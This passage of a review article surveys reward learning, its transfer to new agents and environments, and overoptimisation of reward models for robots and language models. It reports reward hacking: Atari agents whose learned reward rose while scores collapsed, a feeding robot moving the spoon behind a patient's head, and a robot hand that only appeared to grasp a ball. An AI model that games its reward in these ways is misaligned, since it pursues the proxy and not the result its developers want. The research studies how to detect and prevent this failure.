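The study attributes part of this failure to the dynamics, but it also identifies a cause that would operate even if the environment stayed the same. Late in training, the classifier is shown only policies that behave almost like the expert, and it gradually loses the ability to recognise bad ones. This matters when its reward is used to train a new policy, which starts out behaving badly. On Half-Cheetah, the final classifier from a related imitation method, GAIL, gave poor behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour. The AIRL rewards that Szot and colleagues plotted had a similar weakness, giving almost no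 guidance away from the demonstrated paths.

Fu and colleagues knew of this problem and trained their classifier on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. The later study's method, DARL, instead saves a copy of the classifier every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the copies, so that early copies can guide a policy that has just started learning. It also removes information about the next state from the classifier's inputs, but still lets the reward depend on actions. The learned and true rewards then agreed in 91% to 94% of cases, and new policies scored nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

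DARL has a setting for how much information about the next state to remove. Removing too little leaves the reward tied to the old dynamics, while removing too much discards information needed for the task. The comparison also comes from DARL's developers, who had more reason to tune DARL than the methods they compared it with.

### Two attempts to defend adversarial IRL

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that other groups got poor results partly because they trained the policy with the wrong algorithm. Several had used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. Zhang and colleagues learned the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh experience, then trained the new policy with SAC.

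The experiments covered three pairs of mazes and two changes to the ant, one that disabled legs and one that doubled their length. In the paper's plots, policies trained with SAC on rewards learned with PPO did nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward in all five cases. The PPO rewards did less well in most cases when PPO trained the new policy. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

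Their explanation is that the bonus for varied actions leaks into the reward. They derive that learning with SAC gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π*(a′|s′)],

where f is a function of the state and α is the size of the bonus. The last term depends on the best policy in the training environment and so on its dynamics. But this term arises because the derivation assumes that the expert had no such bonus. In the theory of Fu and colleagues, both the expert and the learner have one, and the term disappears.

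Two of the researchers and another colleague gave a different explanation in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), where they blame the instability that comes from learning from old experience. SAC both adds the bonus and reuses experience, so comparing it with PPO cannot show which explanation is right. The practical finding is the same in both papers, and it means that whether a learned reward transfers can depend on the algorithm used to learn it.

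Both papers also criticise the decomposability condition, with some justification. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of three rooms. Whatever it does, it is equally likely to stay there or drift into either end room, and it cannot leave an end room. All three rooms are linked, as the condition requires, but only by chance movements. Because the robot's actions never affect where it goes, we cannot learn from demonstrations which end room the expert prefers.

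The papers propose a replacement based on the matrix P, which holds the probabilities of moving between states under the best policy. With |S| states and I as the identity matrix, they require

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that large environments almost always satisfy this. They prove it for environments with randomly drawn transition probabilities and for environments where a few obstacles block some moves.

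Neither step of the argument is convincing. The proof that the rank condition is enough averages over the expert's actions, leaving one equation per state. For any discount factor below 1, those equations have a solution no matter what the learned reward adds to the true one, so they cannot show that the addition is constant. In the random model, nearly every state can lead directly to every other, which is not true of most mazes. This argument that AIRL should usually work is weaker than the evidence from the PPO experiments that it can work.

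### Watching the expert in more than one place

Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out rewards that fit the first. If the expert goes left before builders swap the exits and right afterwards, a reward for reaching B fits both choices, but the stored rewards of 0 and −9 fit only the first.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that more data from one environment cannot always replace a second. They use rewards that are weighted sums of features, as in Lavaland. Each demonstration shows that the expert's route ξ⁺ is at least as good as some alternative ξ⁻, so the weights w must satisfy

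w·(φ(ξ⁺) − φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

A feature that never differs between routes can have any weight, like the lava missing from Alice's training map. More generally, if a second environment allows feature differences between routes that no combination of differences in the first can produce, some wrong reward fits all possible evidence from the first but conflicts with the second. The choice of environment can matter even when both contain the same features. In one pair of gridworlds, a reward taught in the first layout worked in both, but some rewards consistent with teaching in the second could fail in the first.

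Larian and colleagues then built an algorithm for a teacher who knows the true reward. It picks environments that together rule out as many wrong rewards as possible, then picks informative feedback within them. They compared it with choosing feedback at random, using the same budget, on two families of 50 small grids, with ten grids from each family held out for testing. Rewards learned from the algorithm's choices led to zero regret on the held-out grids in one family and close to zero in the other, which contained lava. Random feedback led to more regret in both.

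With demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 environments in the first family, compared with 5.2 for random teaching, so its gain came from choosing better lessons rather than using more environments. But a teacher who can state the true reward as four weights, as in the lava grids, could give those weights directly to the robot. The experiment shows how well the right lessons can work, but not how a teacher who doesn't know the true reward would find them.

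### Letting the learner choose the environment

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments for demonstrations without knowing the true reward. This suits a laboratory that can easily change a floor's friction or an object's mass but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration.

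For each available environment, their method estimates how much changing each part of the reward would change the best behaviour. The learner cannot learn about a part of the reward from an environment where that part has no effect on behaviour. After a warm-up that visits every environment in turn, the learner asks for a demonstration in the environment where it expects to learn most about the parts that are still uncertain. He and Dragan's method for hand-written rewards chose traffic scenes for a similar reason.

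Villin and colleagues prove a limit on how much return a new policy loses if it trains on the learned reward. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in any environment P is at most of the order of

d⋆d/(nm) + g(P)B²,

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, d⋆ also reflects the noise in the demonstrations, and B limits the size of the reward weights. The term g(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on parts that none of the available environments reveals.

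The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and does not grow with the number of available environments. The second term is zero for environments in the training set but can be large for a new one, and more demonstrations do not reduce it; only a better training set can. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the expert's rate of mistakes is known, the warm-up is long enough, and there are not too many demonstrations per round.

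In the main experiment, the researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations from a choice of ten random 20-state environments, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. Rewards learned in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others in the "uniform" sets, but transferred well to some and poorly to others in the "mixed" sets. The table gives losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

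| Method | Environments with demonstrations | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice without warm-up | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active choice after warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, an earlier method for choosing environments | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, its classifier used as the reward | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
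| Copied policy | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Policy trained to imitate robustly | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward transferred worse than the copied policy in both sets. Arora and Doshi expected the opposite. The new agent optimises every part of the reward, including the parts the demonstrations left undetermined, while the copied policy at least repeats choices that made sense in the original environment.

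Demonstrations from several environments reversed the ranking. On the uniform sets, taking the environments in turn cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them actively reduced it only slightly more. Active choice helped much more on the mixed sets, where some environments added little new information.

The researchers also used sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Without the warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the accessible squares is worth more than another. A solvable maze might never reveal this, because the expert heads straight for the goal.

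The proof depends on the warm-up, but these small problems did not need it, and it made results slightly worse. The problems are also far simpler than the ant, since each environment had few states and the researchers could calculate the best policy exactly. With many environments the method needs a lot of computation, because it must work out a separate policy for each. Villin and colleagues suggest extending it to neural networks by learning the features first and applying the calculation only to the last layer, but they have not yet tested this.

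## New agents trained on frozen preference rewards

A reward learned from demonstrations gives little guidance to a new agent that starts out behaving badly, because demonstrations mostly show good behaviour. Comparisons can fill this gap. A judge watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one, so clumsy behaviour also provides information, and the judge does not need to be able to do the task. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward fitted to comparisons sometimes fails to train a new agent, even in the environment where they had fitted it.

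### Fitting a reward while an agent trains

Most of this work uses the *Bradley–Terry model* to learn the whole reward, not just a correction to a hand-written one as in the traffic and insulin simulators. In this model, the higher the total reward the network gives to a clip's steps, the more likely the judge is to pick that clip.

Suppose the network gives one clip of a running robot a total reward of 3 and another a total reward of 1. The predicted probability that the judge picks the first is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Fitting adjusts the network to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. If every clip shows a robot running, the comparisons do not determine how running should score relative to lying on the ground.

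Researchers usually fit the reward in a loop. The agent practises on the current reward, the judge compares clips of its recent behaviour, and the researchers refit the network to all the comparisons so far. If the agent finds a bad behaviour that the network scores highly, clips of it soon reach the judge, who can rank them lower. A new agent that trains on the frozen network gets no such correction.

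### A better first agent with worse successors

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions. A program chose the preferred clip in each comparison, using Bradley–Terry probabilities calculated from the true reward. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds.

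The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten resulting rewards, and trained five new agents on each from random starting weights, for a total of 50. The robot, learning algorithm and number of comparisons stayed the same.

Original agents that practised for longer earned more true reward, but new agents trained on the rewards learned alongside them earned less. A developer who judged each reward by its original agent's performance would therefore have chosen the worst one to reuse. Pan and colleagues needed stronger learners to expose the faults in their hand-written rewards, whereas a new agent using the same algorithm was enough to expose the faults in these learned ones.

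McKinney and colleagues suspect the mix of clips is the cause. In an example run with the largest budget, nearly all the clips showed high-scoring behaviour, because the agent was already running well in most rounds. In a run with the smallest budget, the clips ranged from bad to good. A network fitted mainly to good running may give poor guidance to an agent that can't yet run, much as the classifiers in adversarial IRL stopped detecting bad behaviour. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment varied the practice time and didn't directly vary the mix of clips.

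### High rewards in an unvisited room

A second experiment shows how one bad value in an unfamiliar place can ruin a new policy. The world is a 20-by-20 grid, divided in half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room, with true rewards between −1 and +10 per square. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside room, and the network's reward values there were largely arbitrary. The network gave some outside squares a higher reward than any inside.

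McKinney and colleagues then calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward. When the reward was a single network, some of these policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When it was an *ensemble*, the average of five networks fitted to different random samples of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as its original agent.

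Suppose five networks all score the best inside square at about 10, because the comparisons cover it, but score one unvisited square at 14, 3, −2, 6 and 1. A policy based on the first network alone goes to the unvisited square, but one based on the average of all five stays inside, because the unvisited square averages only 4.4. Averaging would not help if all five networks made the same mistake. The ensemble barely changed how well the original agents did, so the researchers saw its benefit only when they tested new policies.

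Longer practice did not have this effect in a 10 by 10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner. Beyond 400,000 steps of practice, the learned reward moved further from the true one as measured by EPIC, but new policies did not get worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple world the original agent either finds the best policy or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, so there is no gradual decline. The evidence that more practice harms new agents therefore comes from one simulated robot with a simple reward. The judge in these experiments also chose exactly according to the formula used to fit the reward, which real people would not do.

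### The same failure in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw new agents fail in more complex environments. They trained agents on nine games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's score. They then froze the reward learned in the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

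The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward was still changing, even though the finished reward should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The network's reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards, and they recommend that people keep giving feedback during training. This feedback protects the agent from reward hacking, but it also keeps changing the reward. A delivery robot moved to a second building would need new human judgements there, whereas reward transfer requires the old reward to work unchanged.

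In several games, comparisons made by contractors led to worse results than comparisons made by the program. The contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Developers often check a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons that weren't used to fit it. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 behaviours perfectly, except that it puts one terrible behaviour first. Only 0.2% of possible pairs include that behaviour, so the model predicts at least 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But an agent that looks for the highest reward will still pick the terrible behaviour.

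*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* measured this gap on three simulated robot tasks. The researchers fitted each learned reward to 52,326 comparisons, then trained agents on either that frozen reward or the hand-written reward that had generated the comparisons. The results below are averages of three runs.

| Task | Correct predictions on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with hand-written reward |
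|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing agents higher than the agents trained on the hand-written reward, so poor training does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the average scores were 277 for the failing agents and 124 for the others.

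The feeding robot failed because almost all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The true reward falls as the distance between spoon and mouth, |d|, increases, but the network learned to reward a low value of d itself. d and |d| are equal in front of the face, but d becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth scores better than one at the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

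Hand-written rewards have a further advantage in simulators, which can calculate them from information the agent lacks. In another feeding experiment, the researchers hid the food from both the agent and the learned reward. The agent succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the learned reward included information about the food. With the hand-written reward, an agent that could not see the food succeeded 99% of the time. In the scratching task, performance improved greatly when the researchers gave the network a hand-written signal for whether a scratch had occurred.

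Other remedies did not work. A penalty for leaving the range of the fitting data made results worse because agents learned to exploit the penalty too. In a preliminary test, the researchers collected new comparisons over 50 rounds of further training, but the policies remained poor. Feedback during training is therefore less reliable than the Atari results suggest.

HalfCheetah was a partial exception. When trained on the largest set of comparisons, its learned reward correctly scored the agent trained on the true reward above the one trained on the learned reward. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Their clips also ranged from expert to random behaviour, which is consistent with what McKinney and colleagues suspect, that narrow data caused the failures on the same robot.

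### Newer tests with other feedback and harder search

Rewards learned from broad data still trained new agents poorly in some environments. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) fitted rewards to six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, on clips from agents at many stages of training. It then trained new agents on the frozen rewards in ten environments. In three environments, agents trained with some kinds of feedback matched the expert. In others, such as the simulated robots Swimmer and Ant, agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

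The correlation between the learned and true rewards did not predict how well the agents performed. It was high for Ant, where agents did poorly, and lower for Humanoid, where they performed almost as well as the expert.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, optimized harder against frozen rewards without training new agents. At every step, their robot planned by starting from the actions that a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour would take. It generated 256 random variations, scored each with the learned reward and acted on a weighted average of them. Searching harder means giving more weight to the highest-scoring plans. The planner used an exact simulator, so it predicted the results of its actions correctly.

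The table gives average true returns. The "perfect" reward is the true one.

| Task and source of comparisons | Copied policy, no search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | Perfect reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
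| Opening a drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search on the learned reward lowered the true return in every row. Hopper is weaker evidence, because hard search did badly there even with the perfect reward. The plans looked only 20 steps ahead, too few to foresee some falls. In a fifth task, opening a window, search on the learned reward helped at every number of comparisons tried.

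For the drawer, the reward that Bakshi and Bose fitted to human comparisons predicted 97% of the test comparisons correctly, more than any other reward they fitted. Yet the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs of hard search. The person who made the comparisons, one of the researchers, had been unable to choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers filled in the true order of every pair, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The person had judged the easy pairs almost perfectly, but the planner has to choose between plans that are nearly alike.

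A short proof shows why harder search makes the same errors more costly. Suppose the learned reward's errors across N candidate plans have standard deviation σ, and the planner spreads its choice equally over the k plans with the highest scores. The true gain can then fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

σ√(N/k − 1).

With 256 plans, choosing among the best 128 risks a shortfall of σ, while choosing only the best risks about 16σ. A test on old clips does not measure the error that matters, which is the error on the plans that the planner considers. One drawer reward predicted 88% of test comparisons correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidates correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns.

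These experiments also weaken the case for ensembles. Bakshi and Bose averaged the outputs of five networks and subtracted their standard deviation, which lowered the scores of plans the networks disagreed on. When a program supplied the comparisons, hard search opened the drawer in all ten runs, up from 11 of 20 with a single network. When humans supplied them, it did so in only one of ten, and plate-sliding did not improve. Networks fitted to the same comparisons shared many mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

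Choosing better clips helped more. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from the planner's own behaviour, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the ensemble raised it to 975, above the copied policy's return.

### When a cue stops working in a changed world

In all of these tests the environment stayed the same. Changing the environment can also break a cue the network relies on, as happened in a gridworld in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. A goal block appeared in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 for reaching it. The researchers trained a network on these true rewards rather than on comparisons. The agent covers the goal block when it reaches it, so the network learned a shortcut of outputting 1 if no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise.

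The researchers then put goal blocks in both corners. When the agent reached one, the other was still visible, so the network output about 0 instead of the true reward of 1. New agents trained on this reward still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one. The output was slightly negative when the agent was not on a goal, so reaching a goal still earned the most reward. The researchers point out that the reward would have failed completely if the environment had included an object that erased all the goal blocks, but they did not test this.

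The underwater shooting game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network predicted reward from the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. Agents trained on its predictions scored 712 points with the display and 540 without, compared with 1,746 and 934 for agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward therefore fell further short with the display than without it. This shows that a network can rely on the wrong cue and still transfer, as long as its errors do not change which behaviour scores best.

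In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fitted rewards to comparisons in which a simulated robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour. When they swapped the colours, the share of comparisons that the reward for picking up a cube predicted correctly fell from 98% to 54%. With camera images as input, it fell from 83% to 17% for picking up a cube and from 100% to 5% for pulling one. Scores that far below 50% mean the network was following colour rather than size.

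Varied data helped, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two. A reward fitted to images from all four correctly predicted between 53% and 87% of the colour-swapped comparisons. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) adds variety by creating new environments in which to ask for comparisons, and its rewards worked better in unfamiliar environments than those of earlier methods.

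Hwang and colleagues also attached a reason to each comparison, such as "because the cube is larger", and trained the network to explain the choice by that reason. Its accuracy on the colour-swapped images rose to at least 96% in all four tasks. In separate experiments without images, policies trained on these rewards succeeded more often in the colour-swapped scenes. A program supplied the reasons, which were always correct. A person giving reasons would have to know which feature matters and put it into words, which is much of the work of writing a reward by hand.

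## Reward models for language and the limits of optimising them

A reward model for language must score many answers unlike those in its training data, because a language model can answer one question in more ways than anyone could compare. By contrast, a robot arm choosing between two cubes has few ways to go wrong.

Developers usually fit the reward model to human comparisons of answers from a starting policy, using the Bradley–Terry model. Training then moves the policy's answers away from those that people compared, even if the prompts stay the same.

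To limit this drift, developers often subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. For a prompt x, the best policy under the penalised reward gives an answer y with probability

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/λ),

where r̂ is the learned reward. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting policy are ordinary and correctly score 0, while the remaining one is useless but scores 10. With λ = 1, training multiplies the weight of the useless answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it then makes up 96% of the new policy's answers. With λ = 2 it makes up 13%. As in the robot tasks, a reward model that is accurate on its original data can still produce a bad policy, and Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, make the same point in a theoretical analysis.

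### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before its answers get worse. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

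They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy itself does not change, and the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

In reinforcement learning, the policy's parameters change and the researchers measured the divergence as training went on. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

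best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 samples.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
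| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten samples give most of the gain, but increasing the number to 60,000 loses a third of the gain. The proxy score rises with each row of the table because the highest of 60,000 scores is on average higher than the highest of 150.

With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = e³, or about 20, which is a KL divergence of about 400. This later peak does not make reinforcement learning safer, because the two methods have different coefficients in practice and reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

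The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgements as the true objective, and a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

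Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less under optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, by contrast, larger networks exploited faults in hand-written rewards that smaller ones did not. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but in this case a learned reward transferred to a stronger learner about as well as to a weaker one.

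In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. This result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Then the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x̂ is

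E[X | X̂ = x̂] = x̂ × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2, and those with a proxy score of 6 have an average gold score of 3. The average gold score is lower than the proxy score but still rises with it.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range of the data used to fit the proxy. If longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after extra words stop helping. The feeding robot that pushed the spoon past the patient's mouth likewise followed a trend too far.

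New comparisons can correct such a trend. Suppose developers split a distance d into k equal stages and refit the reward to new comparisons at each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

In the illustration, covering a distance of 20 in four stages instead of one would raise the gain from about 5 to about 12, though these figures come from a calculation rather than an experiment.

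The gold model cannot show whether human labels match what people want. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The gold model also gives consistent scores, whereas human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. It has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. If both models wrongly give a strange answer a high score, the experiment counts it as a success. A gold model can therefore favour learned rewards, much as benchmarks with a hand-written true reward favour hand-written ones by construction.

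### How much extra data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so each further improvement requires many more draws. In this model, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. The gain over the starting policy therefore cannot exceed

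σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit. The allowed divergence should then grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller allowance wastes some of the data, and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

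To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, each fitted to M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. On 128 new prompts, the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew roughly in line with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0% and √M 80.3%. The data therefore rule out growth as fast as √M but hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. The trend persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

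The improvement on new prompts is evidence of transfer, although it may not come from the number of comparisons alone. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each. The larger sets were therefore also more varied. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human preferences.

### The same answer in different words

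A reward model can also fail when an answer's wording or layout changes but its quality does not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for instance by renaming the variables in a program.

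Ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench all lost accuracy when tested on altered text. In many cases accuracy dropped below 50%, worse than guessing. Among the seven models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so the ranking on the standard test was a poor guide to the ranking on altered text.

In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution gives its final answer in a box and every wrong one gives it under a heading. Swapping the two layouts reduced accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. The models had partly learned to reward the box, much as the robot reward models had learned to follow a cube's colour.

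Wu and colleagues then trained a model to give an answer y and a paraphrase ỹ of it similar scores. For a prompt x and a human rating s, the training minimised

(r̂(x, y) − s)² + α(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, ỹ))²,

where α, set to 10, controls how much the agreement between paraphrases matters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Subject | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
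|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Coding and mathematics | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases made the model more accurate on altered text in three of the four subjects and less accurate in the fourth, safety. It also made the model somewhat less accurate on the original text in all four. The drop in accuracy from original to altered text is therefore smaller partly because accuracy on the original text was lower to begin with.

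Some of the benefit still transferred. The model was trained only on paraphrases, but it also handled quotation marks, typing errors and the other changes better. It improved on altered coding and mathematics text too, although its training data were open-ended conversations with no dedicated examples from either subject. When the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers or to choose answers for further training, a language model judge rated the paraphrase-trained model's results higher in up to 59% of comparisons.

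### Refitting the reward to the current policy

Training on paraphrases prepares a reward model for changes in wording, but not for the answers that a policy drifts towards. Developers could collect new comparisons of those answers, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes reweighting the old comparisons instead.

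The straight line that best fits the left end of a curve differs from the one that best fits the right end. Similarly, if a reward model cannot reproduce human judgement everywhere, the best fit for the starting policy's answers is not the best fit for the current policy's answers. More data from the starting policy would not close this gap.

For a comparison between a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the weight is

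w = [π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x)] / [π₀(y⁺|x) π₀(y⁻|x)],

where π is the current policy. If training has made both answers twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much. If it has made both half as likely, the comparison counts a quarter as much. The reward model then fits best where the current policy now writes. The method needs no new human labels, but it can only shift attention among answers that people have already compared.

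Refitting after every update would take too much computing power. Ackermann and colleagues instead trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model with the new weights and continued training, usually for two or three rounds. At each round they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy, since the new reward should be more accurate near that policy.

The experiments covered text summarisation and chatbot answers, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model providing the labels. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold model rated the policy's summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. Across six combinations of task and policy, the gain ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points, but in summarisation only the 1-billion-parameter policy had more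 than one run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold model, the method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of the gain may come from resetting the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting itself. In a separate single run on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Resetting the penalty while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method.

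The weights were also nearly equal in practice. Weights for whole answers can become enormous and make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001, which makes a comparison with a weight of one million count only about 1.4% more than a comparison with a weight of one. Part of the remaining gain may come from replacing the reward model with a newly fitted one, whose mistakes the policy has not yet learned to exploit.

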